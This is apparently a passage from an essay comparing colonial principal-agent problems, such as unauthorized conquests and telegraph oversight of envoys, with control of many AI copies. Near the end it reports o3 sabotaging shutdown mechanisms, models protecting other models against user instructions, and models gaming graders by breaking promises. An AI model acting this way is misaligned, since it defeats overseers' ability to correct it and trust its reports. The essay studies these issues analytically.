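These percentages are shares of successful conquests, however, and don't measure how likely an agent was to disobey. If the cable helped ministers organise more conquests, the unauthorized share would fall even if agents overseas behaved as before. The table suggests that ministers organised more conquests and that agents also changed their behaviour, since places with a station had more authorized conquests and far fewer unauthorized ones. Territories with a telegraph station were also likely to be ones that foreign merchants and governments already cared about, and ministers may have watched them more closely for that reason.

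Failed attempts are missing too, because they leave little trace in the records. In 1919 members of the Italian armed forces, led by the writer Gabriele D'Annunzio, seized the Adriatic port of Fiume against orders from Rome. Fiume was only 120 kilometres from Italy's pre-war border, and *Inadvertent Expansion* treats the seizure as a case from well into the age of rapid communication. But Italy gave Fiume up the following year under pressure from its allies, so it does not count among the 55. Anderson suspects that unauthorized ventures fail more often than planned ones. If so, the unauthorized share of all attempts would be higher than 22 per cent. Nobody knows whether including the missing attempts would widen or narrow the gap between places with and without a telegraph.

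Of the ten unauthorized seizures that took place within reach of a telegraph, six date from the First World War, according to Anderson's notes, when British, French and Japanese forces took German colonies in Africa and the Pacific. He suggests that the confusion of war may explain some of these. The other four are western Malaya in 1874, North Borneo in 1888, eastern Morocco in 1904 and Manchuria.

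### Why the capital so often kept what it had not ordered

Anderson explains these episodes as a principal-agent problem, but most of the agents he describes were not thieves like the factors who traded on their own account. Some wanted promotion or glory, but more often, he argues, they and their ministers wanted different things because they were in different places. A minister has to think about the whole empire, rival powers and voters at home, so a quarrel on a distant border seems small. An officer on that border is responsible for little else and faces its dangers every day, so he wants to act quickly. On this view, much of the divergence comes from the officer's position, and sending a more honest man would not remove it.

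Once the officer has acted, the money has been spent and the lives lost, the public tends to side with its own soldiers, and withdrawal looks humiliating. Ministers who would never have ordered the conquest therefore often keep it, unless doing so risks economic isolation or war with a serious opponent. In Anderson's data, 9 per cent of geopolitically risky expansions were unauthorized, against 32 per cent of the others. Agents knew how their superiors were likely to react, which encouraged them to act without orders.

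A fast message is most useful before the agent acts. In 1878, shortly before his agent in southern Africa began the conquest of Zululand, the British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach told a colleague, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." But *Inadvertent Expansion* gives three reasons why a telegraph might not have been enough. Cables reached coasts long before they reached the interior. The centre still relied on the agent for information about events. And an agent could ignore a clear order. The French general Thomas Robert Bugeaud openly advised commanders to burn their instructions so that they would not be tempted to read them.

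### Two British envoys in Japan

British diplomacy in Japan allows a closer comparison, because one minister worked without the cable and it arrived during his successor's term. Rutherford Alcock, the first British minister there, landed in 1859 with orders to defend Britain's treaty rights and encourage trade. Instructions took two to three months to reach him. Within two months of arriving, he discovered that the American envoy outranked him, so he promoted himself and wrote home to explain. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, confirmed the new rank. Nicholls remarks that London could hardly have withdrawn it four months after the Japanese had begun dealing with Alcock at that rank.

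Alcock later started a battle in much the same way. In June 1863 Japanese warships fired on an American merchant vessel in the Shimonoseki Straits, which the anti-foreign Chōshū clan controlled, and the straits were effectively closed to trade for a year. Alcock organised an international fleet to destroy the clan's guns. Russell heard of the plan in August 1864 and wrote to recall him, then wrote again a few days later to caution against military action. Both letters were still at sea when the fleet appeared in the straits on 1 September. Chōshū surrendered a week later. Russell read Alcock's cheerful account of the victory on 27 November and replied with approval, but by then Alcock had received only the letter of recall. He sailed for England believing he was in disgrace, found on arrival that he was considered a success, and was next posted to Beijing.

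In his defence, Alcock wrote that ministers 14,000 miles away could not be blamed for misjudging events, but that he could be if he failed to see what was in front of him. This is the case for delegation. Russell's change of mind seems to support it, but is poor evidence that he would have authorized the attack if Alcock had been able to ask. Russell approved only after an easy victory, on the strength of a report by the man whose conduct was in question, and on Anderson's account ministers will accept a successful action they would have forbidden.

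Harry Parkes, who succeeded Alcock in 1865, could consult London by telegraph from 1871 onwards. In July 1875 he telegraphed that Russia and Japan were reportedly planning to attack Korea, and urged the navy to occupy Port Hamilton, a Korean harbour, within the week. London checked his report by telegraph with the British ministers in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard nothing of the kind. The Foreign Office then ordered Parkes to drop the idea of occupying the port, and no partition of Korea followed.

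Nicholls thinks that without the cable Parkes would probably have gone ahead. Nearly twenty years earlier, as acting consul at Canton, Parkes had helped to turn a dispute over a boat called the *Arrow* into the Second Opium War before London knew what was happening. But he did ask for permission in 1875, so he may not have been willing to act without it. It is clearer that the telegraph made it harder for agents to mislead London, as well as shortening the delay. With separate lines to several capitals, the Foreign Office could compare one agent's report with what others knew, in days rather than months.

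Otherwise Parkes's work changed little. He still did most of his business in handwritten despatches, and London still knew almost nothing about Japan. In 1872, members of a House of Commons committee asked him very basic questions about the region. Ernest Satow, who became minister in 1895, used the telegraph constantly, but London left him alone too. Soon after arriving, he asked the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, for instructions. Salisbury told him to attend to commerce, and Satow heard little after that, although he sent Salisbury seventy-eight semi-official letters. Salisbury had declared in 1889 that the Foreign Office existed by virtue of the telegraph, but he had other crises to deal with and did not want to take up difficult questions in East Asia.

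London took control of policy towards Japan only when it began to care about the country, some thirty years after the telegraph cable reached Nagasaki. The Foreign Office set up a Far Eastern department in 1899. Ministers and officials in London then designed the Anglo-Japanese Alliance of 1902, while the envoy in Tokyo mainly delivered their drafts.

### Manchuria, 1931

The Japanese conquest of Manchuria is the strongest counterexample to the idea that fast messages produce obedience. The Kwantung Army, a Japanese force of about 10,400 men, guarded a leased territory and a railway there. Two of its staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted to seize the whole region, but the cabinet in Tokyo wanted to keep the peace with China and avoid isolating Japan.

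The Japanese government had plenty of warning. On 4 September 1931 the Foreign Ministry received a telegram about a plot among young army officers. A week later the emperor questioned the war minister about discipline. On 15 September the consul general at Mukden telegraphed that the army was assembling troops and would probably act soon. The War Ministry sent General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to stop it.

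An accomplice at army headquarters in Tokyo cabled the plotters that Tatekawa was coming and that they should strike before he arrived. The plotters brought the attack forward from 27 to 18 September, the day he was due. Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out. At 10.20 that night a lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway so that the army could blame Chinese troops, and the invasion began.

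The cabinet met at eight the next morning, less than ten hours after the explosion, and decided to contain the fighting. The war minister sent the order at six in the evening. By then the army had taken Mukden and Changchun, about 300 kilometres up the railway line. On 23 September the cabinet ordered the army to keep out of northern Manchuria. In November the army marched on the northern city of Tsitsihar, and by February 1932 it also held Harbin.

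The army's near-monopoly of information helped it. The consulates had few staff and often relied on army sources, and the railway's managers sympathised with the officers. But the consul's warning did reach the cabinet, which understood it but lacked the power to make the army obey. Under the constitution the armed forces answered to the emperor, not to ministers, and custom gave staff officers in the field wide freedom over operations. The invasion was also very popular, and its casualties were low. Prime Minister Wakatsuki complained that he was powerless to restrain the military, and plots for a coup and for his assassination gave him good reason to be afraid. His government fell in December, the new one accepted the conquest, and the army promoted the two officers who had plotted the invasion.

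*Inadvertent Expansion* attributes Japan's seizure of Manchuria, the last unauthorized expansion by a great power in its data, to weak civilian control of the army rather than poor communications. Unauthorized expansion by weaker states has continued into the age of telephones and satellites. Dan Altman and Melissa Lee, whose work Anderson cites, estimate that militaries may have acted without civilian orders in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950. In 1983, for example, Nigerian troops seized islands in Lake Chad against their president's orders.

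The small model assumed that an agent under central command obeys, and it is easy to see what happens without that assumption. Suppose there is a chance q that the agent ignores an order and follows his own aims. The expected loss under central command becomes

(1 − q)(s²D + k) + qb².

If the very disloyal agent (b² = 400) ignores one order in ten, the centre loses 311.8 over a 300-day link, only slightly more than the 302 it would lose if he always obeyed. With half a day's delay, it loses 42.25, compared with 2.5 if he always obeyed, and 40 of that 42.25 comes from the orders he ignores. The cable still greatly reduces the total loss, but disobedience accounts for nearly all of what remains, and even faster messages would barely reduce it.

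### Did the telegraph end the envoy's independence?

Lord Palmerston is said to have exclaimed, on receiving his first diplomatic telegram, that this was the end of diplomacy. Spokojny (2023), reviewing a book on ambassadors, notes that the prediction never entirely came true. Historians disagree about how close it came. Nicholls reads Nickles's *Under the Wire* as concluding that the telegraph eventually devastated the autonomy of the man on the spot. Headrick had argued earlier, in *The Invisible Weapon*, that the telegraph did not dramatically increase control at the edges of empire, because telegrams were expensive and often garbled and officials there were too independent. Nicholls's view is closer to Headrick's, at least for Japan before 1900.

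The two positions are closer than this makes them sound. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, Nickles also found that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy. He and Headrick also studied different places. Nickles's main cases are an Anglo-American crisis in 1812, before the telegraph, the *Trent* affair of 1861, and the Zimmermann telegram. The last two were matters between major powers, whose governments had every reason to follow them closely, while Headrick's officials worked in places that ministers seldom thought about.

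Evidence from Ceylon gives Headrick some further support. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, found that the telegraph added to the existing system of correspondence but did not transform how the colony was governed. He had begun with the hypothesis that fast messages could centralise colonial government and weaken the governors. To test it, he compared telegrams sent between London and Ceylon, and within the island, with letters and memos from the same period. The telegraph was still useful, and Fletcher examines its role in a cholera outbreak, a riot and the collapse of a bank.

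The model may explain why both sides can find good evidence. Even with no delay, central command loses k, so it beats delegation only where k is smaller than b². Suppose London's ignorance of Japan makes k = 12. In ordinary consular business Parkes's aims are close to London's, with b² = 9. With half a day's delay, the Foreign Office would lose 12.5 by deciding for him and 9 by leaving him alone, so it leaves him alone. Over Port Hamilton his aims are far from London's, say b² = 400. Deciding for him still loses 12.5, but leaving him alone would lose 400, so the Foreign Office steps in. Before the cable, it could not usefully have done so.

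On this reading, the telegraph took away the envoy's freedom to start wars long before his freedom to run the legation. The second change needed a smaller k, meaning officials in London who knew something about Japan and had time to think about it. The numbers are only illustrative, but the order of events fits. The cable came in 1871, the veto in 1875, the specialist department in 1899 and the alliance in 1902.

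Speed also had a drawback that the model leaves out. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* quotes the permanent under-secretary at the Foreign Office complaining that the telegraph put everyone in a hurry and tempted officials to answer off-hand what they ought to have considered. Nickles similarly argues that faster disputes invited more emotional decisions. The old delay had included time to think. Derby, the foreign secretary in 1875, handled Parkes's alarm well partly because he used some of the time the cable had saved to ask Berlin and St Petersburg about it.

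### How far the test applies to AI

Dwarkesh Patel's automated firm would have both faster messages and more loyal agents, whereas the telegraph only made messages faster. The Japanese officers who conquered Manchuria were not copies of their principal, so their disobedience is no evidence that copies would disobey. It does count against any argument that infers control from fast communication alone, because Tokyo had fast communication and Ishiwara used the same cables to act before its messenger could intervene.

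The effect of speed probably carries over to AI. In Anderson's data, the unauthorized share is much smaller where a telegraph was available, and an AI centre that learns of a copy's plan within a second could forbid it, as London forbade the occupation of Port Hamilton. But the copy would have to report the plan before acting, or the centre would need another source, as the Foreign Office had. The centre would also need a way to stop a copy that went ahead anyway.

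Local knowledge is harder to judge from this history because telegrams conveyed it so poorly. A copy of an AI could send the centre everything it had read and done, instead of twenty expensive words. If London stayed ignorant of Japan because telegrams were short, a centrally run AI should do much better. But Satow's long letters from Tokyo went by ordinary mail, cost little and mostly got no answer, which suggests that London was short of attention rather than information.

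## Whether parallel processing lets the centre decide everything

A centrally run AI could give each letter like Satow's to a separate copy of itself, as Dwarkesh Patel's automated firm would. But the centre must also combine what the copies have read and keep its orders consistent. Some parts of that work cannot start until others have finished, so adding copies speeds it up only to a point.

### Combining a thousand reports

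Suppose an empire has 1,024 posts, and each sends home a ten-page report. The ruler wants one ten-page summary of them all before deciding anything. A clerk can merge two documents into one in a day, so a single clerk would need 1,023 days, or nearly three years.

With 512 clerks, each merges two reports on the first day, leaving 512 summaries. On the second day, half the clerks merge those in pairs, leaving 256, and after the tenth day only one remains. In general, merging N reports takes about log₂ N rounds, the number of times you must halve N to reach 1. Hiring more clerks would not help, since the first day's work contains only 512 pairs. But doubling both the posts and the clerks would add only one day.

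Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity. He measured efficiency by the number of processors and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision. In the example, 32 clerks would take 36 days. Each would spend 31 days merging a batch of 32 reports, and merging the results would take five more. Sixteen times as many clerks would finish only 3.6 times as fast.

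This time is part of the delay D. In the small model, with s² = 1 and k = 2, if merging takes ten days and telegrams take half a day, the loss is 12.5 under central command and 9 under delegation to the fairly loyal agent. A centre that waits for the full summary should therefore delegate to him even once it has the telegraph. If an AI took one minute over each round, the ten rounds would add less than 0.01 to the loss.

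The damage also depends on how quickly conditions change. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, found that a larger organisation gains by spreading its risks and sharing information and costs, but loses because slow processing keeps recent information out of its decisions. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, found that the best hierarchy is smaller when its environment changes faster, and can be larger when lower offices make some of the decisions. An AI that merged reports in minutes could therefore grow far larger than Lord Salisbury's Foreign Office before its information went out of date. It would lose some of this advantage if its rivals were also AIs and events moved as fast as it did.

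Faster processing does not restore the detail that summaries leave out. A ten-page final summary holds about 4,500 words, or about four for each post. Four words would be enough for a count of beaver skins, because the overall total can be calculated from the totals below it, but not for Richard Thelwall's explanation of why his storehouse still needed repair.

### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning of the economy, arguing that the missing detail was often exactly what a decision required. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct production by setting prices and targets. Hayek granted that a group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers depends on knowing which ship has space this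 week. Officials who turn such facts into statistics must lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what somebody should do.

Hayek added that economic problems arise only because things change. If conditions stayed as people expected, a board could draw up one plan and keep to it. National totals look steady only because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. A planner who watches the totals misses these adjustments.

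Hayek argued that the "man on the spot" also needs information from elsewhere to fit his decisions to everyone else's. In a market, prices give him most of that information. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and buyers all over the world use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

In the small model's terms, Hayek argued that k is large. He also argued that prices reduce m, the loss from agents acting without knowing what the others are doing, even if nobody reads all the reports. Making agents perfectly loyal would not answer his argument, since none of his examples involves a dishonest agent. But his remedy needs a market. A fort commander has no price from which to learn how badly the next fort needs his troops, so in a war the centre may have to coordinate the forts itself, even though it knows less than each commander.

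Hayek's point about statistics is weaker against an AI, because a copy doesn't have to reduce what it knows to statistics. It can send its whole record, and the centre can search it later for details nobody thought important at the time. The centre still lacks anything the copy never recorded, and it still has to know what to look for.

### How AI reopens the argument

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could overturn much of Hayek's conclusion. They model a business, such as a chain of cafes, in which either headquarters or the local managers own the assets. Central ownership does best when headquarters can obtain and process the local knowledge and decisions in one place also strongly affect results in another.

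Let N be the number of cafes and K the number that headquarters can process. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that value the manager could obtain without headquarters. If the cafes are alike and headquarters can obtain the local knowledge, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafes and α = 0.2, the condition requires joint direction to make a manager's effort 4.8 times as valuable if headquarters can process only 25 cafes. If it can process all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below these figures.

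α is there because human managers need a reason to learn their neighbourhood's tastes, and owning the shop gives them more of one. A loyal copy presumably needs no such reward, so α can be set to zero. The condition then becomes λ > N/K, which means that a centre with perfectly loyal copies still needs enough attention for all of them.

An AI centre can take in far more than a human one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, whereas AI models by 2025 could read hundreds of pages at once, and sometimes a couple of thousand. Suppose each copy can read 1,000 pages at once. Eleven copies could then read the empire's 1,024 reports and write 90 pages each, and a twelfth could read all 990 pages. This would take two rounds instead of ten, and the last copy would see nearly a page about each post instead of four words. With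 a million posts, though, even three rounds would leave the last copy less than half a word on each. The centre of a very large AI would have to leave most matters to copies lower down or look closely at only a few.

Some firms centralised decisions long before such models existed. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer traffic. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that a centre can use some of the knowledge Hayek thought it could never gather. But these businesses were unusually well suited to central control, because their shops resembled one another and head office could quickly see from sales figures whether a decision had worked.

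Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that not all decisions will move to the centre. People can read a face or a tone of voice in ways that are hard to record, and systems that learn from past data do badly in rare situations. Local decisions can be faster or more dependable when the centre is far away or links break, and laws may require a human to decide. Local control may also do better in turbulent periods. No plan can foresee every event, and the machines themselves may create more of them. This last concession could be serious, because new AI agents in the field add to N as well as to K. If both double, N/K does not change. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI and communications keep improving.

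### Experiments with teams of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using models up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a centralised team, one agent divided the task, gave the parts to the others, and checked and combined their results. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers. Most teams had three or four members. The table gives each team's success rate as a percentage change from that of the single agent.

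| Task | Single agent's success rate | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

The financial task divided well because one agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone to the crafting grid and make the wall in three turns. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3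 per cent.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. This made the comparison fair, but messages between agents used up tokens that could have gone into solving the problem. A centre with more computing power would lose less to these messages. It might still gain little from adding agents, because the study's best-supported finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time.

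Central checking did limit errors. By one measure, coordination failures multiplied errors 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. This measure uses the record of each run to estimate the extra work that failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. In centralised teams on the web research task, stronger models working under a weaker coordinator did better than the reverse, which is a problem for any plan that puts most of the intelligence at the centre.

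A second experiment shows that loyal agents can still coordinate badly. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) had teams of up to five agents work on sets of twenty programming subtasks. All the agents in a team used the same model and had the same goal. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When the agents divided the work among themselves, the median team worked at only 0.88 times the speed of one agent, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote their teammates' finished work, and started subtasks before others had completed the parts they depended on. They also used tokens on messages, some of which only offered encouragement.

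These agents had no private trade to protect, so their failures support Rohin Shah's objection to Wei Dai that agents with shared aims can still find it hard to work together. Assigning tasks from above solved much of the problem, but teams with fixed assignments waited longer for their slowest member, a median of 2.64 seconds a round compared with 1.42. The experimenters also knew in advance how the subtasks depended on each other, which a governor or general seldom does.

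Even good assignments run into Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on s processors, the work goes at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as on one. With p = 0.9, five agents can be 3.6 times as fast as one, but ten thousand agents cannot be even ten times as fast. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that the law set a ceiling on what their teams gained. When most subtasks depended on earlier ones, teams used nearly six times as many tokens on average to work 1.13 times as fast.

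Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 records of teams of agents at work. They attributed 44 per cent to the design of the system, 32 per cent to "misalignment" between agents, and 24 per cent to poor checking of results. By "misalignment" they mean that agents lost track of what the others knew or were doing, not that they wanted different things. The models were mostly from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, but newer work finds the same kind of problem. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that agents often exchange messages successfully and still fail to combine what they know. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes teams in which every agent is right, given what it can see, but the joint result is wrong. Giving the agents the missing information fixed this, but varying how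 they reasoned did not.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count the success of single agents in favour of centralisation, since one agent that sees the whole problem avoids these mistakes. That success also counts against a centre that adds copies of itself to attend to more at once, because the copies must then tell one another what they have seen.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Kim and colleagues suggested that, on a fixed budget, the quality of each agent's reasoning drops sharply beyond three or four agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents proved after 88 hours that the equations can break down,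 and took another 17 hours to produce a version of the proof that a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The controversy concerns other mathematicians' unpublished work, which OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw.

The 10,000 agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or about 13 million each. The agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments had an average of 4,800 tokens for a whole trial. OpenAI's run therefore did not have the fixed token budget that had made small teams seem to perform so badly.

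OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could talk only among themselves, and told some groups to seek a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others to seek a breakdown. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. No one centre decided everything, and the arrangement looks more like Dai's divisions, which mostly run themselves, than like Patel's chief executive, who reviews everything.

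The agents sent 2.7 million messages, only about three an hour for each agent. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so unless many messages went to several recipients, more than nine pairs in ten never communicated directly. Most agents evidently did not need to know what most of the others were doing.

According to CNN, Anthropic said that in another large run that month, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. An outside researcher thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. A database search is easy to divide because each agent can search one part without waiting for the others. Finding out what the enzymes do is harder, and their function was still unknown in early October.

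Searches like these can also tolerate many failures, because only one agent has to succeed. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995 per cent, and a proof checker can throw out the failures. A ruler with 10,000 agents running border posts needs every one of them to avoid disaster. If each independently has a one in a thousand chance of starting a war by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is also 99.995 per cent.

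The Navier–Stokes problem also stayed the same for all 88 hours, so s² in the small model was zero and delay did no harm beyond the wait itself. The problem statement was short enough to give every agent in full, so k was close to zero too. A territory, by contrast, changes while the centre studies it, partly because opponents respond to what the centre does. A ruler also has no equivalent of a proof checker. After Rutherford Alcock's attack at Shimonoseki, London could not rerun 1864 to see whether patience would have opened the straits more cheaply.

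Some of the work of governing can be divided among copies of an AI. Ten thousand copies could examine ten thousand tax returns or trading licence applications, provided that each decision depended mainly on its own file and people could appeal against mistakes. Much of the business of a consulate or a fur post is like this. But when ten thousand posts ask for the same reserve regiment, no copy can grant one request without knowing how urgent the others are, even if separate copies can read them all in seconds. The enemy may also have moved by the time the regiment arrives.

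## Whether copies of one model keep the same aims

When the copies running ten thousand posts all request the same reserve regiment, the centre can rank their requests only if each copy reports its post's need honestly. A copy that wants the whole territory defended has a reason to do so, but one that wants its own post defended has a reason to exaggerate, even if the two have identical weights. The claim that copies share values, which sets b to zero in the small model, therefore depends on what kind of aim the weights produce and whether each copy keeps that aim as it gains experience.

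### What copies have in common

Copies start with the same weights, but weights only partly determine how a copy acts. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, trace an AI agent's goals to six sources: its training data, the examples and rewards of alignment training, further training on tasks with checkable answers, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the environment. The first three shape the shared weights, while the other three reach each copy through its context and can differ between copies.

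A developer can copy a model's weights alone, the weights and instructions, or the weights, instructions and conversation so far. Copying all three gives the closest match, but only until the two copies read different things. If the developer then trains one copy further, its weights change and it is no longer a copy in the strict sense.

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, ask how the law could hold an AI agent responsible when agents can split, merge and vanish. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her property so that the court cannot seize it. The court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although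 they are identical in both. Likewise, we can't tell from identical weights alone whether ten thousand copies of a model are one agent or ten thousand rivals.

### Aims about the world and aims about oneself

An aim is "indexical" if only the agent's own success satisfies it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful may want to be the one that helps the user, rather than want the user to get help from any source.

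Suppose two copies each run a trading post, and the centre has one relief ship. Sending the ship would add 10 to the first post's trade or 4 to the second's, and each copy knows only the figure for its own post. If both copies want the greatest total trade, they report the true figures, and the centre sends the ship to the first post and gains 10.

Now suppose that each copy wants the greatest trade "at my post". "My" refers to a different post for each copy, so the copies want different things. If 12 is the highest figure the centre would believe, both report 12. The centre chooses between them by tossing a coin and gains 7 on average, 3 less than before. Wei Dai's claim that copies can ask each other for the truth holds for aims about the world, but not for aims that depend on which copy holds them.

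There is a little evidence about how current models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies as well as themselves. But a warning that a model will never run again also draws attention to survival, which could have produced the same result.

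Loyalty among copies might not help a human principal. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic lists protecting another model as one of the motives models have acted on against a user's instructions. A principal who relies on one copy to report another needs that copy to be as willing to inform as Captain Atwell's crew.

### Working for the score

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The resulting model could aim to do the task well, or it could aim to have its own work score well. Models with either aim behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer intended.

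Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model a little further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

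| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. A separate experiment used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

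After the extra training, the two copies no longer had identical weights. But they had started with the same disposition, and opposite beliefs about who was marking their work were enough to make them behave in opposite ways. Copies at distant posts could form different beliefs by reading different things, although the experiment did not test this.

A copy that works to raise its score will serve the centre as long as the centre sets the score and can see the work being scored. If the centre scores each post separately, two such copies at different posts will compete for the relief ship. If it scores their combined trade, they have a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to exaggerate the total.

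Rauba and colleagues treat teams of AI agents as a principal-agent problem and want to borrow the remedies economists developed for people. Their example is a mine owner who cannot see whether a worker digs hard. The mine yields $2,000 if the worker finds gold and $500 otherwise, and hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the worker and raises this to about $1,433.

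Such a bonus works only on a worker who wants something for himself. A copy that only wants the mine to prosper doesn't need one, and a copy that wants a high score may find it easier to convince the owner that there is gold. Rauba and colleagues also suggest adapting tournaments, in which agents compete for a prize, but training copies this way might give them the self-interested aims that the centre wants to avoid.

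Their framework also separates an agent's hidden character before its appointment from its hidden conduct afterwards. Copying helps a great deal with hidden character, because a centre that tests one saved copy learns something about every copy made from it. The Hudson's Bay Company had to judge each recruit separately.

### Shulman's resets and Hanson's reply

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) uses this advantage in a plan for keeping copies of emulations loyal. Emulations are computer models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's work. The operator would save the state of one emulation, then test copies of it with psychological examinations and staged situations and observe the software directly. If the copies proved loyal, the operator could make any number of new ones from the saved state. Experience might gradually change their values,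 so the operator would delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one.

The plan requires copies that accept deletion because they care more about the group's aims than about their own survival. Shulman called such a group a superorganism. He thought copies of one saved state could staff an army, bureaucracy and police force without ideological drift, and could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two rival countries could also exchange arms inspectors who were regularly reset to a saved state, so that neither side could use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

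Shulman also expected resets to make the copies more productive, because each short job could begin with an emulation at its freshest and most alert. If a job required learning, the operator could let a copy learn, save a new snapshot of it, and use that for the remaining work.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson replied that he thought Shulman was picturing values as a small file that is no harder to install everywhere than to vary from place to place. Hanson doubted that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He pointed out that organisms and firms share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one.

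He also thought that relying on brief copies of a single emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs become specialists, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their knowledge. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. Evolution has already fitted people for loyal teams, so selecting further for loyalty might make them less mentally agile.

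Hanson's last objection was that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, as the programming teams that overwrote their own members' work later showed. He also argued that agents with different values can cooperate through property, contracts and trade, and that an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anybody created it. He conceded that workers in one line of business would probably all be copies of one highly trained emulation and would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

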